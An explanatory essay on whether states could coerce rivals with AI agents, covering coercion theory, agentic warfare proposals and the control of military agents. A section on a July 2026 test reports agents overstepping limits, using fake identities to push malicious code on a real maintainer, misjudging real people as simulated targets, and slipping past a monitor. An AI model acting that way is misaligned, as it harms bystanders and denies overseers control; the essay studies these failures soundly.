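# Future War and AI Agents: Could a State Win Through a New Form of Coercion?

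## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Coercion by AI agents is a hypothetical way of winning a war with little or no fighting. In the scenario, a state commands very many AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own, and sends them against the networks of people and machines that keep a rival country working, such as its ports, power supply, military staffs and news media. Cargo stops moving, orders arrive late or wrong, and officials no longer know which reports to believe. Eventually the rival's government decides that giving in would do less harm than holding out, and it concedes what the first state wanted. Since about 2024, strategists, soldiers and technology executives have described versions or parts of this scenario, some as a promise and others as a warning.

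For the scenario to come true, five things have to happen in order:

1. The state controls capable agents. They do what it intends, and they stop when it tells them to.
2. The agents reach the networks of people and machines on which the rival depends, by breaking into computers, by approaching people, or both.
3. They slow, disrupt or steer those networks enough for the rival's leaders to feel it.
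4. The rival gives way. Someone with the authority to concede does so.
5. The result lasts. A government that concedes on Monday and takes it back once the ports reopen has not lost much.

The whole chain fails if any step fails, so it can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to. For illustration, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33). Nobody has measured the actual odds. The first three steps depend largely on technology and organisation, but the fourth depends on a choice by another government, and writers on the subject tend to give it little attention.

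### Agents and networks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and acting without a person's approval of each step. For example, a travel assistant told to get someone to Lisbon by Friday for under 300 euros searches for flights, fills in the forms, pays, and rebooks if the airline cancels. A chatbot that only lists the airlines flying to Lisbon is not an agent. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, lists an agent's components as perception, memory, planning and tool use. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), by Jean-Marc Rickli and Tobias Knappe of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), adds that agents can interact with each other under minimal human supervision. The scenario depends on this ability because it needs agents to work in teams.

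A human-machine network is a set of people, institutions, software and equipment that depend on one another to do a job. In a supermarket's network, tills record what customers buy, a program turns the sales into orders, warehouse staff pick the goods and drivers deliver them. An attacker could empty the shelves by wrecking the lorries. It could also alter the sales figures, so that staff and drivers would work as usual but deliver the wrong goods. A power grid and its operators, or an army staff and its data systems, are vulnerable to the same two kinds of attack.

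The clearest evidence of what agents can do in late 2026 comes from computer intrusion. Just Security, an online law and security journal, reports that Chinese actors used a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic to automate 80 to 90 percent of one large cyber campaign. It calls this the first known large campaign that an AI system mostly planned and executed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had gained access to the internet. According to *Red Kraken*, an article by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community, as a way of completing the test. The break-in supports step two of the chain but complicates step one.

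Rickli and Knappe had judged in April 2026 that many real-world uses of agents were still experimental and that agents had been rather ineffective. That assessment already looks out of date for computer intrusion. The two break-ins provide no evidence about whether agents could do the other jobs in the scenario, such as wearing down a ministry's judgement or turning its staff.

### Deterrence, compellence and brute force

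Whether such a campaign would count as coercion depends on what the word means. The standard account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling distinguishes two things that military force can do. The first, which he calls brute force, is to take, hold or destroy something without needing the opponent's consent. A strong enough army can occupy a province or throw out an invader this way.

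Force can also hurt, but hurting gains nothing directly. Apart from sport and revenge, its only use is to make somebody behave differently to avoid more of it. Coercion uses this power to get an opponent to choose what the coercer wants, by threatening or inflicting harm that the opponent's choice can stop. The victim must therefore expect the harm, know what the coercer wants, and be able to avoid the harm by complying. A victim who will be killed whatever it does has no choice to make. Schelling observed that the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve, unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used.

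In *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, Tami Davis Biddle (2020) explains that coercion leaves the threatened side to decide the outcome. She reports that soldiers dislike this because they believe in fighting an enemy rather than bargaining with it. This has led to confused terminology, as when one unpublished draft of American joint doctrine used Schelling's word for a type of coercion to mean brute force, which is the opposite of coercion.

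Coercion can take the form of deterrence, which is meant to stop an opponent from starting something, or compellence, Schelling's word for making an opponent do something or stop what it is already doing. In the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling explains that the two differ in timing and initiative. A state that deters can lay a minefield, which marks the line the opponent must not cross, and then wait, indefinitely if necessary. A state that compels usually has to start doing something harmful and keep it up until the opponent acts. It must set a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can always wait another day, and specify how far the opponent must retreat. It must also be able to bear the pressure it applies, stop once the opponent complies, and convince the opponent that it will stop, a promise called assurance.

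All this makes compellence hard. Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that it succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Most versions of the AI scenario depend on compellence, since the attacker wants the rival to give something up.

Either form can work through punishment, by threatening the opponent with pain, or through denial, by persuading the opponent that its own plan will fail.

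Two of Schelling's side remarks bear directly on human-machine networks. He noted that a driver can bully others off the road by threatening a collision, but that the threat will not work against an unmanned vehicle. Likewise, an attacker can break the machines in a network or feed them false data, but can frighten only the people who depend on them into a concession. His second remark concerned the first raids on London in 1940. The bombs were pure violence to the Londoners beneath them, who might have panicked, but to Churchill and his government they were a source of inefficiency because they made people late for work. It therefore matters which people an attack hurts, because pain at one level of decision can be only a loss of strength at the level above, where governments concede.

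### Manipulation, and four cases

Schelling's scheme has no obvious place for manipulation, the fourth category, which means changing what people do by shaping their beliefs or options without their noticing. Unlike coercion, which fails if the target misses the threat, manipulation needs no threat and tends to fail if the target notices it.

Whether an action is coercion or brute force depends on its purpose as often as on the instrument used. A naval blockade is ordinarily coercion, because the blockaded side decides how long to hold out. As Schelling wrote, cutting off supplies does little on the first day and not much more on the second. The blockade is compellence if the demand is that the other side withdraw from somewhere. The same blockade would be brute force if its purpose were to keep ammunition from an army until it could no longer fight.

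Disabling an air-defence network is brute force, because the attacker's aircraft can then get through whether or not the defender agrees. Schelling included "disarm and disable" in his list of things a country can do forcibly. The operation might also frighten the defender into talks, but its success does not depend on that.

A covert influence campaign involves no threat or demand. Suppose such a campaign convinces voters that a disputed island is worthless, and they elect a government that drops the claim. The attacker has won without a concession, and the losing side may never learn that there was a contest. *Channeling Augustus*, a CSIS commentary on AI agents in information operations, describes "agentic trolls" as the successors of earlier bots. A campaign by such agents would be manipulation while its authorship and purpose stayed hidden.

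A threat to cut off a country's electricity is the purest coercion of the four, because the attacker has not yet damaged anything. The threat is compellence if it demands that the country withdraw its troops, and deterrence if it warns the country not to cross a border. Schelling gave the example of landlords, who rarely evict tenants by force because they have learned that it is better to turn off the water and electricity and let the discomfort build, which is slower and less likely to start a fight. A state that cuts the power without warning, to blind a headquarters on the morning of an invasion, is using brute force, and announcing the attack beforehand would defeat its purpose.

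A state might win by any of these routes, but only the blockade and the electricity threat work by coercion. Predicting that AI agents will win wars is therefore a much broader claim than predicting that they will coerce.

### Where the scenario came from

The idea of winning through networks is older than AI agents. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt argued in a 1993 journal article that the information revolution was transforming warfare, and the research organisation RAND later published an excerpt, *Cyberwar and Netwar* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1995). In a follow-up, *The Advent Of Netwar* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 1996), they described swarm-like conflicts that closely mix the societal and the military, and doubted that the traditional sequence of massing, manoeuvring and fighting would cope with them. Their work outlines the second and third steps of the chain, with people carrying them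 out instead of AI agents.

The earliest version built on advanced AI seems to be an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, in the Journal of Political Risk, quotes a passage in which a coalition of democracies uses AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offers a widening group of countries a share in the benefits of AI if they support its strategy. The passage describes pressure and a bargain but no campaign against a rival's networks, so steps two and three are missing.

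Alexandr Wang, writing in *The Economist* in March 2025, instead predicted that a side with AI agents would move from first strike to decisive victory before weaker forces "even grasp that the game is under way", as quoted in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*. This is a theory of battle that rules out coercion, because an opponent cannot concede a conflict it has not noticed. Proposals for agentic warfare, the use of agent teams in planning, intelligence, logistics and operations, followed in War on the Rocks that April and from Scale AI, which builds such systems for the Pentagon. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), which announced Scale's plan, defined the term as "deterrence by decisional advantage". In Schelling's terms, this is closest to deterrence by denial.

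Two military writers went further and considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that exceeds human ability in all areas. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, imagined what he called a phantasmal war, in which destroying a society's cohesion and shared sense of reality does more damage than bombs. In his fictional history, an American and a Chinese AGI destroy each other's systems within hours in 2030. People are physically unharmed but left with seventeenth-century technology, and neither country is sure who won. Step three succeeds more completely than anyone wanted, but the governments lost control at step one and nobody is left to concede anything. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, asked how officers can still command a war that AGI has pushed beyond the speed of human thought.

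The July 2026 CSIS article that recounts the Hugging Face break-in also comes closest to stating the whole scenario explicitly. It describes a tabletop exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July, in which a bipartisan group from two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington. Beijing was played by Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game opened in summer 2027 with a Chinese naval exercise that amounted to a quarantine of Taiwan. Each side had a limited stock of tokens to spread over ten targets, and needed a three-token lead on a target to win it for that move. Five of the targets were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five were part of the newer layer of AI-run logistics, and included sensor manipulation and prompt injection (slipping instructions to an AI system inside the material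 it reads).

The American players first spread their defences widely. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while rail and aviation kept running. When the players then protected the main transport hubs, the agent hit the ports again and began attacking the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers, terminals and government customers. In the third move, it shifted from trying to stop the system to trying to corrupt the data that logistics programs use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. Jensen and Harding concluded that the exercise had revealed "a theory of cyber coercion suited to a Taiwan crisis".

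The exercise is decent evidence about how an adaptive attacker might choose its targets, but it provides no evidence that the break-ins would succeed, because tokens determined their outcomes.

In this record, several writers reached the idea separately between 2024 and 2026, starting from AI policy, military planning, the philosophy of war and cyber defence. Most reached only some of the five steps.

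### What would make a form of coercion new

A form of coercion could be new in its means, its targets, or the way its pressure produces consent, and these three claims to novelty differ greatly in strength.

New means are the easiest kind of change to show, and agents would be an example if they carried out intrusions that once took a roomful of specialists. But Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in arguing that AI is not a military capability in itself. It resembles electricity more than nuclear weapons because it works by improving other capabilities. New means do not necessarily create a new form of coercion, just as steamships did not when navies began using them for blockades.

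The claim that the targets are new is somewhat stronger, since nobody in 1966 could have corrupted the training data of a cargo-scheduling model. But the dependence under attack is much older. In June 1945, eighty years before anyone proposed doing so with agents, the United States used a supply network to coerce France without a battle. French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied wishes, and their commanders had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and by Schelling's account the message worked.

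The strongest claim is that agents could change how pressure produces consent. Hypothetically, agents might adjust the pressure on each official hour by hour, easing it after every small act of compliance, so that a country yields through hundreds of minor decisions without its cabinet ever debating surrender. This has a precedent in what Schelling called salami tactics, a series of encroachments each too small to provoke a response. Still, a campaign that reliably extracted large concessions this way would deserve to be called a new form of coercion.

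Red Kraken's campaign meets the first two tests. As Jensen and Harding describe it, its theory of victory relied on the time China could gain while American ports and logistics networks recovered. Such a delay works whether or not Washington agrees to anything, so it is closer to the disabled air-defence network than to the threatened power cut. Beijing's other aim, to create domestic political pressure on the US administration, was coercive. The exercise did not test it, because the players allocated tokens among ports, railways and software and never had to decide whether to give up Taiwan.

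## Whether a state can control the agents it uses

A state that wants to coerce a rival with agents needs three kinds of control over them. Legal and physical control depends on who owns the models, chips and data centres, because an owner can set terms of use and switch the system off. Command depends on whether orders and limits reach the agents. Behavioural control depends on whether the agents stay within the orders they receive. A state can have one kind of control without the others. For example, a ministry might own every chip its agents run on, but the agents could still attack the wrong company.

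Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their account, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals agree with the main goal. It also requires the ability to reset goals. Coercion depends unusually heavily on this last ability, because the agents' goal has to change from causing harm to causing none as soon as the opponent gives in.

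### Who owns the agents

Private firms own the strongest models, and often the data centres as well, so states that use these models depend on the firms. In 2026 this dependence led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Claude had been among the few models available on classified networks, and that the American military had used it during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose.

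Negotiations broke down in February. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a district judge in California, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one under a different statute, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive.

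The appeals court's majority pointed to two episodes that bear directly on control. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the Pentagon feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. The court also accepted the concern that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view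 that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The case is still open. Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably take the case.

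So far, the Pentagon has prevailed on who supplies its AI. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with other firms for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Noury (2026) counted seven firms in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, while the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counted eight, including Oracle.

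It is much less clear that the Pentagon got the terms it wanted. OpenAI said in March that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. One unnamed firm's agreement calls for human oversight of any mission in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to a source quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). These conditions resemble the ones over which the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. But Sam Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) uses documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the Pentagon also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.

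The American government can therefore block a company's models more easily than it can direct how the company supplies them. It used this veto again in June, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and forced the company to suspend access until the controls were lifted later that month (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). But the government has not obtained Claude on its own terms. In a coercive campaign lasting weeks, the danger is that a supplier objects halfway through. Hiring several suppliers reduces this danger, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave it as a reason for the May agreements. It would probably not remove the danger, since a campaign built around one model would need retesting before it could run on another.

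A state could also run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. No supplier could then change or withdraw the model. But open models are less capable than the newest closed ones. In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap might matter little for planning truck routes, but it could be decisive in computer intrusion if a defender with a newer model has already found and repaired the flaws that the attacker's model can find.

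All this evidence is American. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese firm would have less room to refuse its government. That eases the problem of private firms owning the agents, but the agents themselves can still disobey the state.

### Commanding agents as subordinates

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes that the Pentagon treat agents as subordinates instead of tools. He bases this on mission command, in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. Nichols has run dozens of agents this way at home since 2023. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers get it, and they keep working within his stated intent when he is unreachable. He wants military units to organise agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions, and field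 them on models the units control, with humans responsible for the risk.

Qualification is the best-supported part of the proposal. Nichols cites results from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who sees a sergeant do something difficult can usually assume that the sergeant can do the easy version too. A commander could not assume this about an agent, and would have to test it on each task.

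The rest of Nichols's argument rests on thin evidence, since the worst likely outcome of his experiment is an unwanted graphics card. He also concedes a large difference between agents and soldiers. A soldier ordered into a position becomes accountable for it, but an agent does not, so the commander must take responsibility for every authority and every risk. Mission command also depends on unstated limits. A lieutenant ordered to get a bridge repaired, for example, does not need to be told not to blackmail the engineer.

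### The July 2026 test

An AISI test in July 2026 showed what can happen when agents receive a goal without stated limits. The institute challenged several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

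One agent, running on Mythos 5, had tried to insert malicious code into a real, public software project. It had created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded and human vigilance stopped them.

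The test consisted of 122 runs across seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish the task they had been set, not rebelling. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Errors in the set-up also led agents in some runs to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its intended scope, but agents overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed. This fits a distinction in the GCSP paper on agentic AI between systems that pursue goals people give them and systems that generate their own. Current agents are the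 first kind, and in this case a goal given by a human was enough to lead to an attack on a stranger.

In one case, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. This matters especially for a state that plans to use many agents, because no commander had created that channel and stopping the first agent would not have closed it.

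### Two investigations

In October, AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations of how far failures of alignment had contributed. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. AISI's researchers replayed the situation in simulation. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In its written reasoning, it often concluded on unsound grounds that the targets were part of the simulation.

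The researchers also rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that the rate of attack did not fall. When the model was wrong about a target, it argued that a real target was simulated, never the reverse. This looks more like reasoning biased towards finishing the task than ordinary confusion. The edited summary identified the target as a real person but did not forbid an attack, so the result does not establish how well explicit prohibitions would work.

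In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic stressed that the safeguards it puts on general-release models had been off. When it replayed the transcript from one particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to runs that reached that point, and most of the original runs did not. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but acknowledged that one of its AI-powered monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified.

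Newer models behaved better in the replays. The institute and the company disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If training explains the improvement, a defence ministry can test its agents in an exercise and expect similar conduct in the field, but if awareness explains it, good conduct in an exercise is only weak evidence of how the agents will behave in the field.

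Nobody knows how common such behaviour is outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models entered real third-party systems after an evaluation partner mistakenly connected them to the internet. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which suggests that severe cases are rare. But an initial scan missed one of the four, which dated from January, and Anthropic identified it only after assembling further transcripts in August. A government that took this long to discover what its agents had done would have a poor basis for assuring anyone about their recent conduct.

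The problem extends beyond one company. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results for Mythos 5 and models from other providers, so changing suppliers probably would not solve the problem.

### Limits enforced from outside

Since the incident, AISI has advised evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, rather than rely on its good conduct, and to restrict in advance what it could do. Evaluators should also justify each grant of internet access and monitor runs as they happen. As Kumari explains, telling an agent to stay out of a service is not enough if it has working credentials and a route to that service. Nvidia has proposed a system based on the same principle, with software that enforces limits on an agent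 and a separate hardware watchdog outside the agent's reach.

The advice is sound for a laboratory, a bank or a military logistics office, but much harder to follow for a state attacking another state's networks. Its agents need internet access to reach their targets, and permission to deceive and break in. AISI rightly cautions that its test conditions do not reflect how companies release models to the public, but they are fairly close to the conditions an attacker would choose. The limits the state can still impose are the most delicate ones, such as allowing agents to deceive the port operator but not the hospital, and only until Friday. In the July test, Mythos 5 failed to tell legitimate targets from bystanders.

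### Promising restraint

A state can win in some of the ways described earlier even if it controls its agents loosely. If it uses agents to disable a radar network and one of them also damages a parcel company, its aircraft still get through. Coercion requires tighter control, because the target must believe that complying will end the harm. A state that cannot reliably stop its agents cannot reliably promise this, which weakens its bargaining position.

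The promise is harder to keep when a state uses more agents. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying on after an order to stop. With 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one carries on is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, if agents fail independently. Copies of the same model probably would not fail independently. They are more likely to behave well for long stretches, then fail in large numbers at once when they meet the same unusual situation.

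The target also has to interpret what it sees. If a port's computers fail two days after a settlement, the cause might be a stray agent, a deliberate violation of the settlement, or someone else using code that an agent left behind. The attacker may not know either, and the confusion could restart the conflict by accident.

The July test offers some reassurance that agents can be stopped. AISI's staff ended every run within about an hour of the alert, and no agent had tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's own systems. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it. The shutdown also depended on the agents running on AISI's machines. An agent running on a computer inside the rival's network might never receive the order to stop if its link home were cut.

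### Armies, privateers and proxies

States have never had perfect control of those who fight for them. Soldiers loot and militias pursue their own feuds, yet governments have still managed to threaten, bargain and make peace. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, allowed for the fact that captains at sea could not immediately know the war was over. Article 2 set a period after ratification, from 12 days off the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant waters, and required each side to return any ship taken after that. The promise to stop fighting was believable because the terms allowed time for stopping and settled what would happen to ships captured late.

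A state with agents could do something similar by announcing a period for winding down, offering to repair damage done afterwards, and helping the target find whatever its agents had left behind. It would have one advantage over the patron of a militia, who may have to bargain with the fighters. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that had been fighting for Moscow in Ukraine, seized the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards the capital, and the Kremlin had to make a deal to end the mutiny. Nobody had to make a deal with the agents in the July test. Investigators can also return a model to the same decision repeatedly to see what it chooses, which they can't do with a human commander.

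The comparison fails because the means states use to keep people in line do not carry over to agents. Governments required privateers to post bonds, and they pay militias and court-martial soldiers. These measures work on people who want money, fear prison and know that a patron will remember what they did. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, so control has to come from its training or from outside limits. Human disobedience also tends to stay within one battalion or valley, whereas a flaw in a model is present wherever the state has deployed it. Winding down honestly would also require the attacker to show its rival where the agents had been and how they got in, and it has strong reasons not to do so if it expects to need those routes again.

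A state could limit the danger by giving its agents permissions that lapse after a few hours unless a person renews them. Its promise to stop would then be easier to believe, because the campaign would end if the state lost contact with its agents. But a defender could also halt the campaign by cutting off that contact, and the agents could no longer carry on when their commander cannot be reached, which is the feature Nichols prizes in his own agents.

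## Outpacing an opponent's decisions

A state that kept its agents under control would still need them to do something its rival could not match. Most writers on agentic warfare expect this to be deciding faster. They describe the contest using the OODA loop, a cycle devised by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do, and acts, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. A side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. This edge is called decision advantage. The term also covers deciding better, but most claims about agents concern deciding sooner.

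### What agents do at each stage

Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) gives the most detailed account. In the observing stage, agents watch the feeds from radars, cameras and intercepted signals, and point other sensors at anything unusual. If a ground sensor picks up a tremor, for example, an agent can turn a camera or a drone towards the spot, predict the path of whatever is moving, and aim the next camera ahead of it.

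Other agents interpret what the sensors find by comparing it with intelligence reports, the weather and normal traffic patterns. They then rank the alerts, so that a ship's crew in a crowded strait at night gets the alert about a hostile drone before those about fishing boats.

In the deciding stage, planning agents draft courses of action and test them in simulations. Scale AI says a plan for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years to write, and even small changes can take months. Its prototype, Thunderforge, combines agents with physics-based simulations to speed this up. The American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were testing it in January 2026.

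Once a commander has chosen a plan, agents would turn it into flight schedules, ship movements and supply runs, and propose changes when something goes wrong. They could also assess the damage after a strike and recommend whether to strike again. Much of this was still a goal in early 2026, and Scale AI described its planning system as less mature than its alerting system.

### The case for moving first

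In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that the first military to adopt agents will gain an advantage that is "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare". They say agents will do in seconds what now takes staffs days or weeks, so an adversary with agents would outperform Western forces that work in decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours. They also argue that if this adversary then moved on to artificial general intelligence, the West could never catch up.

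The article discloses that two of its three authors are executives at Scale AI, who have both a commercial and a patriotic interest in the subject. That does not make them wrong, but they offer no test of their claim. In their main example, which is fictional, a logistics agent detects that iron, copper and coal prices are moving as they did before Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904, and warns the planners. An agent that searched a century of prices would find many such resemblances, most of them not followed by an attack, and investigating each one would slow the staff down.

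*Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a CSIS report by two of the same authors (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), argues that the military staff, with its separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on, has hardly changed in 200 years. It compares three replacements. In a "Networked Staff", each section keeps its job but gets its own agent. In a "Relational Staff", competing teams of agents write whole plans and the commander chooses among them. In an "Adaptive Staff", a small group of people steers planning agents and operations agents that continually correct one another. The report tests all three in scenarios involving a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and an amphibious landing, and the Adaptive Staff performs best.

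The judges were ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Experienced officers took part in three workshops, but none of the three kinds of staff ever ran a campaign. The report's finding that smaller staffs generate more good options faster is therefore mostly a prediction by language models. Jensen and Strohmeyer disclose that the Pentagon's AI office supported the study and that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

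The report is more useful on the weaknesses that might make the fastest staff the easiest to stop. It describes Chinese doctrine as aiming to paralyse American decision networks with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks. When a staff's AI agents depend on one another's data, an attacker has more places to insert false reports. If a staff depends on a few highly trained officers, an attacker could blackmail or assassinate them.

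Scale AI's white paper compares decision advantage to making three chess moves for each of the opponent's. The comparison leaves out the time it takes to carry out a move. A rook crosses the board as soon as the player decides to move it, but a brigade has to load its vehicles and drive. In its later policy brief, *Agentic Warfare*, the company warns that faster tools do not by themselves produce faster adaptation. It recommends giving agents more authority over logistics and planning than over killing or escalation, and preparing simpler methods for when networks fail.

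### How much time a faster decision saves

Suppose moving a brigade takes 72 hours and deciding to move it takes 24, for a total of 96 hours. If agents made the decision 24 times as fast, in one hour, the whole operation would take 73 hours, only 24% less. Cutting the decision from an hour to a second would save little more than another 1%.

Faster decisions save a much larger share of the total time when the action itself is quick. For an air strike with a two-hour flight, the same cut in decision time shortens the total from 26 hours to 3, or by 88%. In computer intrusion, where one step may take seconds, almost all the delay comes from deciding what to try next. Faster decisions should therefore help an attacker most in cyber operations and air strikes, and least in moving troops or clearing mines.

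Speed can also overload an opponent. Suppose a staff can settle 10 decisions a day and an attacker confronts it with 30. The backlog grows by 20 a day and reaches 100 after five days. Clearing those would take the staff ten days, so a decision that comes up on the sixth morning has to wait that long.

That assumes the staff takes questions in order, but a sensible staff would prioritize. If only eight of the 30 daily decisions matter, it can settle those and neglect the rest without much harm. To overload the staff, the attacker therefore needs speed and must also mislead it about which questions are urgent. A defender could use its own agents to sort the queue.

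### Taking people out of the loop

Lacey takes the argument from speed furthest. He expects AI to fully control the decisive early battles in wars after 2030. He argues that any military will lose if it keeps people in the loop, where they approve each action, or even on the loop, where they supervise and can step in. Scale AI wants commanders on the loop, with full autonomy reserved for special cases, such as when jamming has cut communications in an area.

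Lacey's prediction depends on the arrival of artificial general intelligence. His evidence from present systems is that Maven, the Pentagon's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Claude increased the speed another tenfold. American forces achieved these gains with people still approving strikes.

Human approval delays each decision, but it need not limit how many decisions a force can make, because many people can work at once. In one eight-hour shift, 125 officers could review 1,000 targets for an hour each. More than 20,000 American military personnel were using Maven by May 2025, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* (2026).

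The delay matters when a target may vanish within minutes, as a mobile missile launcher can, and it could be fatal against an incoming missile. Lacey's claim is plausible for such fights. In a blockade or a campaign against a country's ports, which might last weeks, taking an hour to think does little harm, and removing that hour adds the risk of escalation faster than either government can follow.

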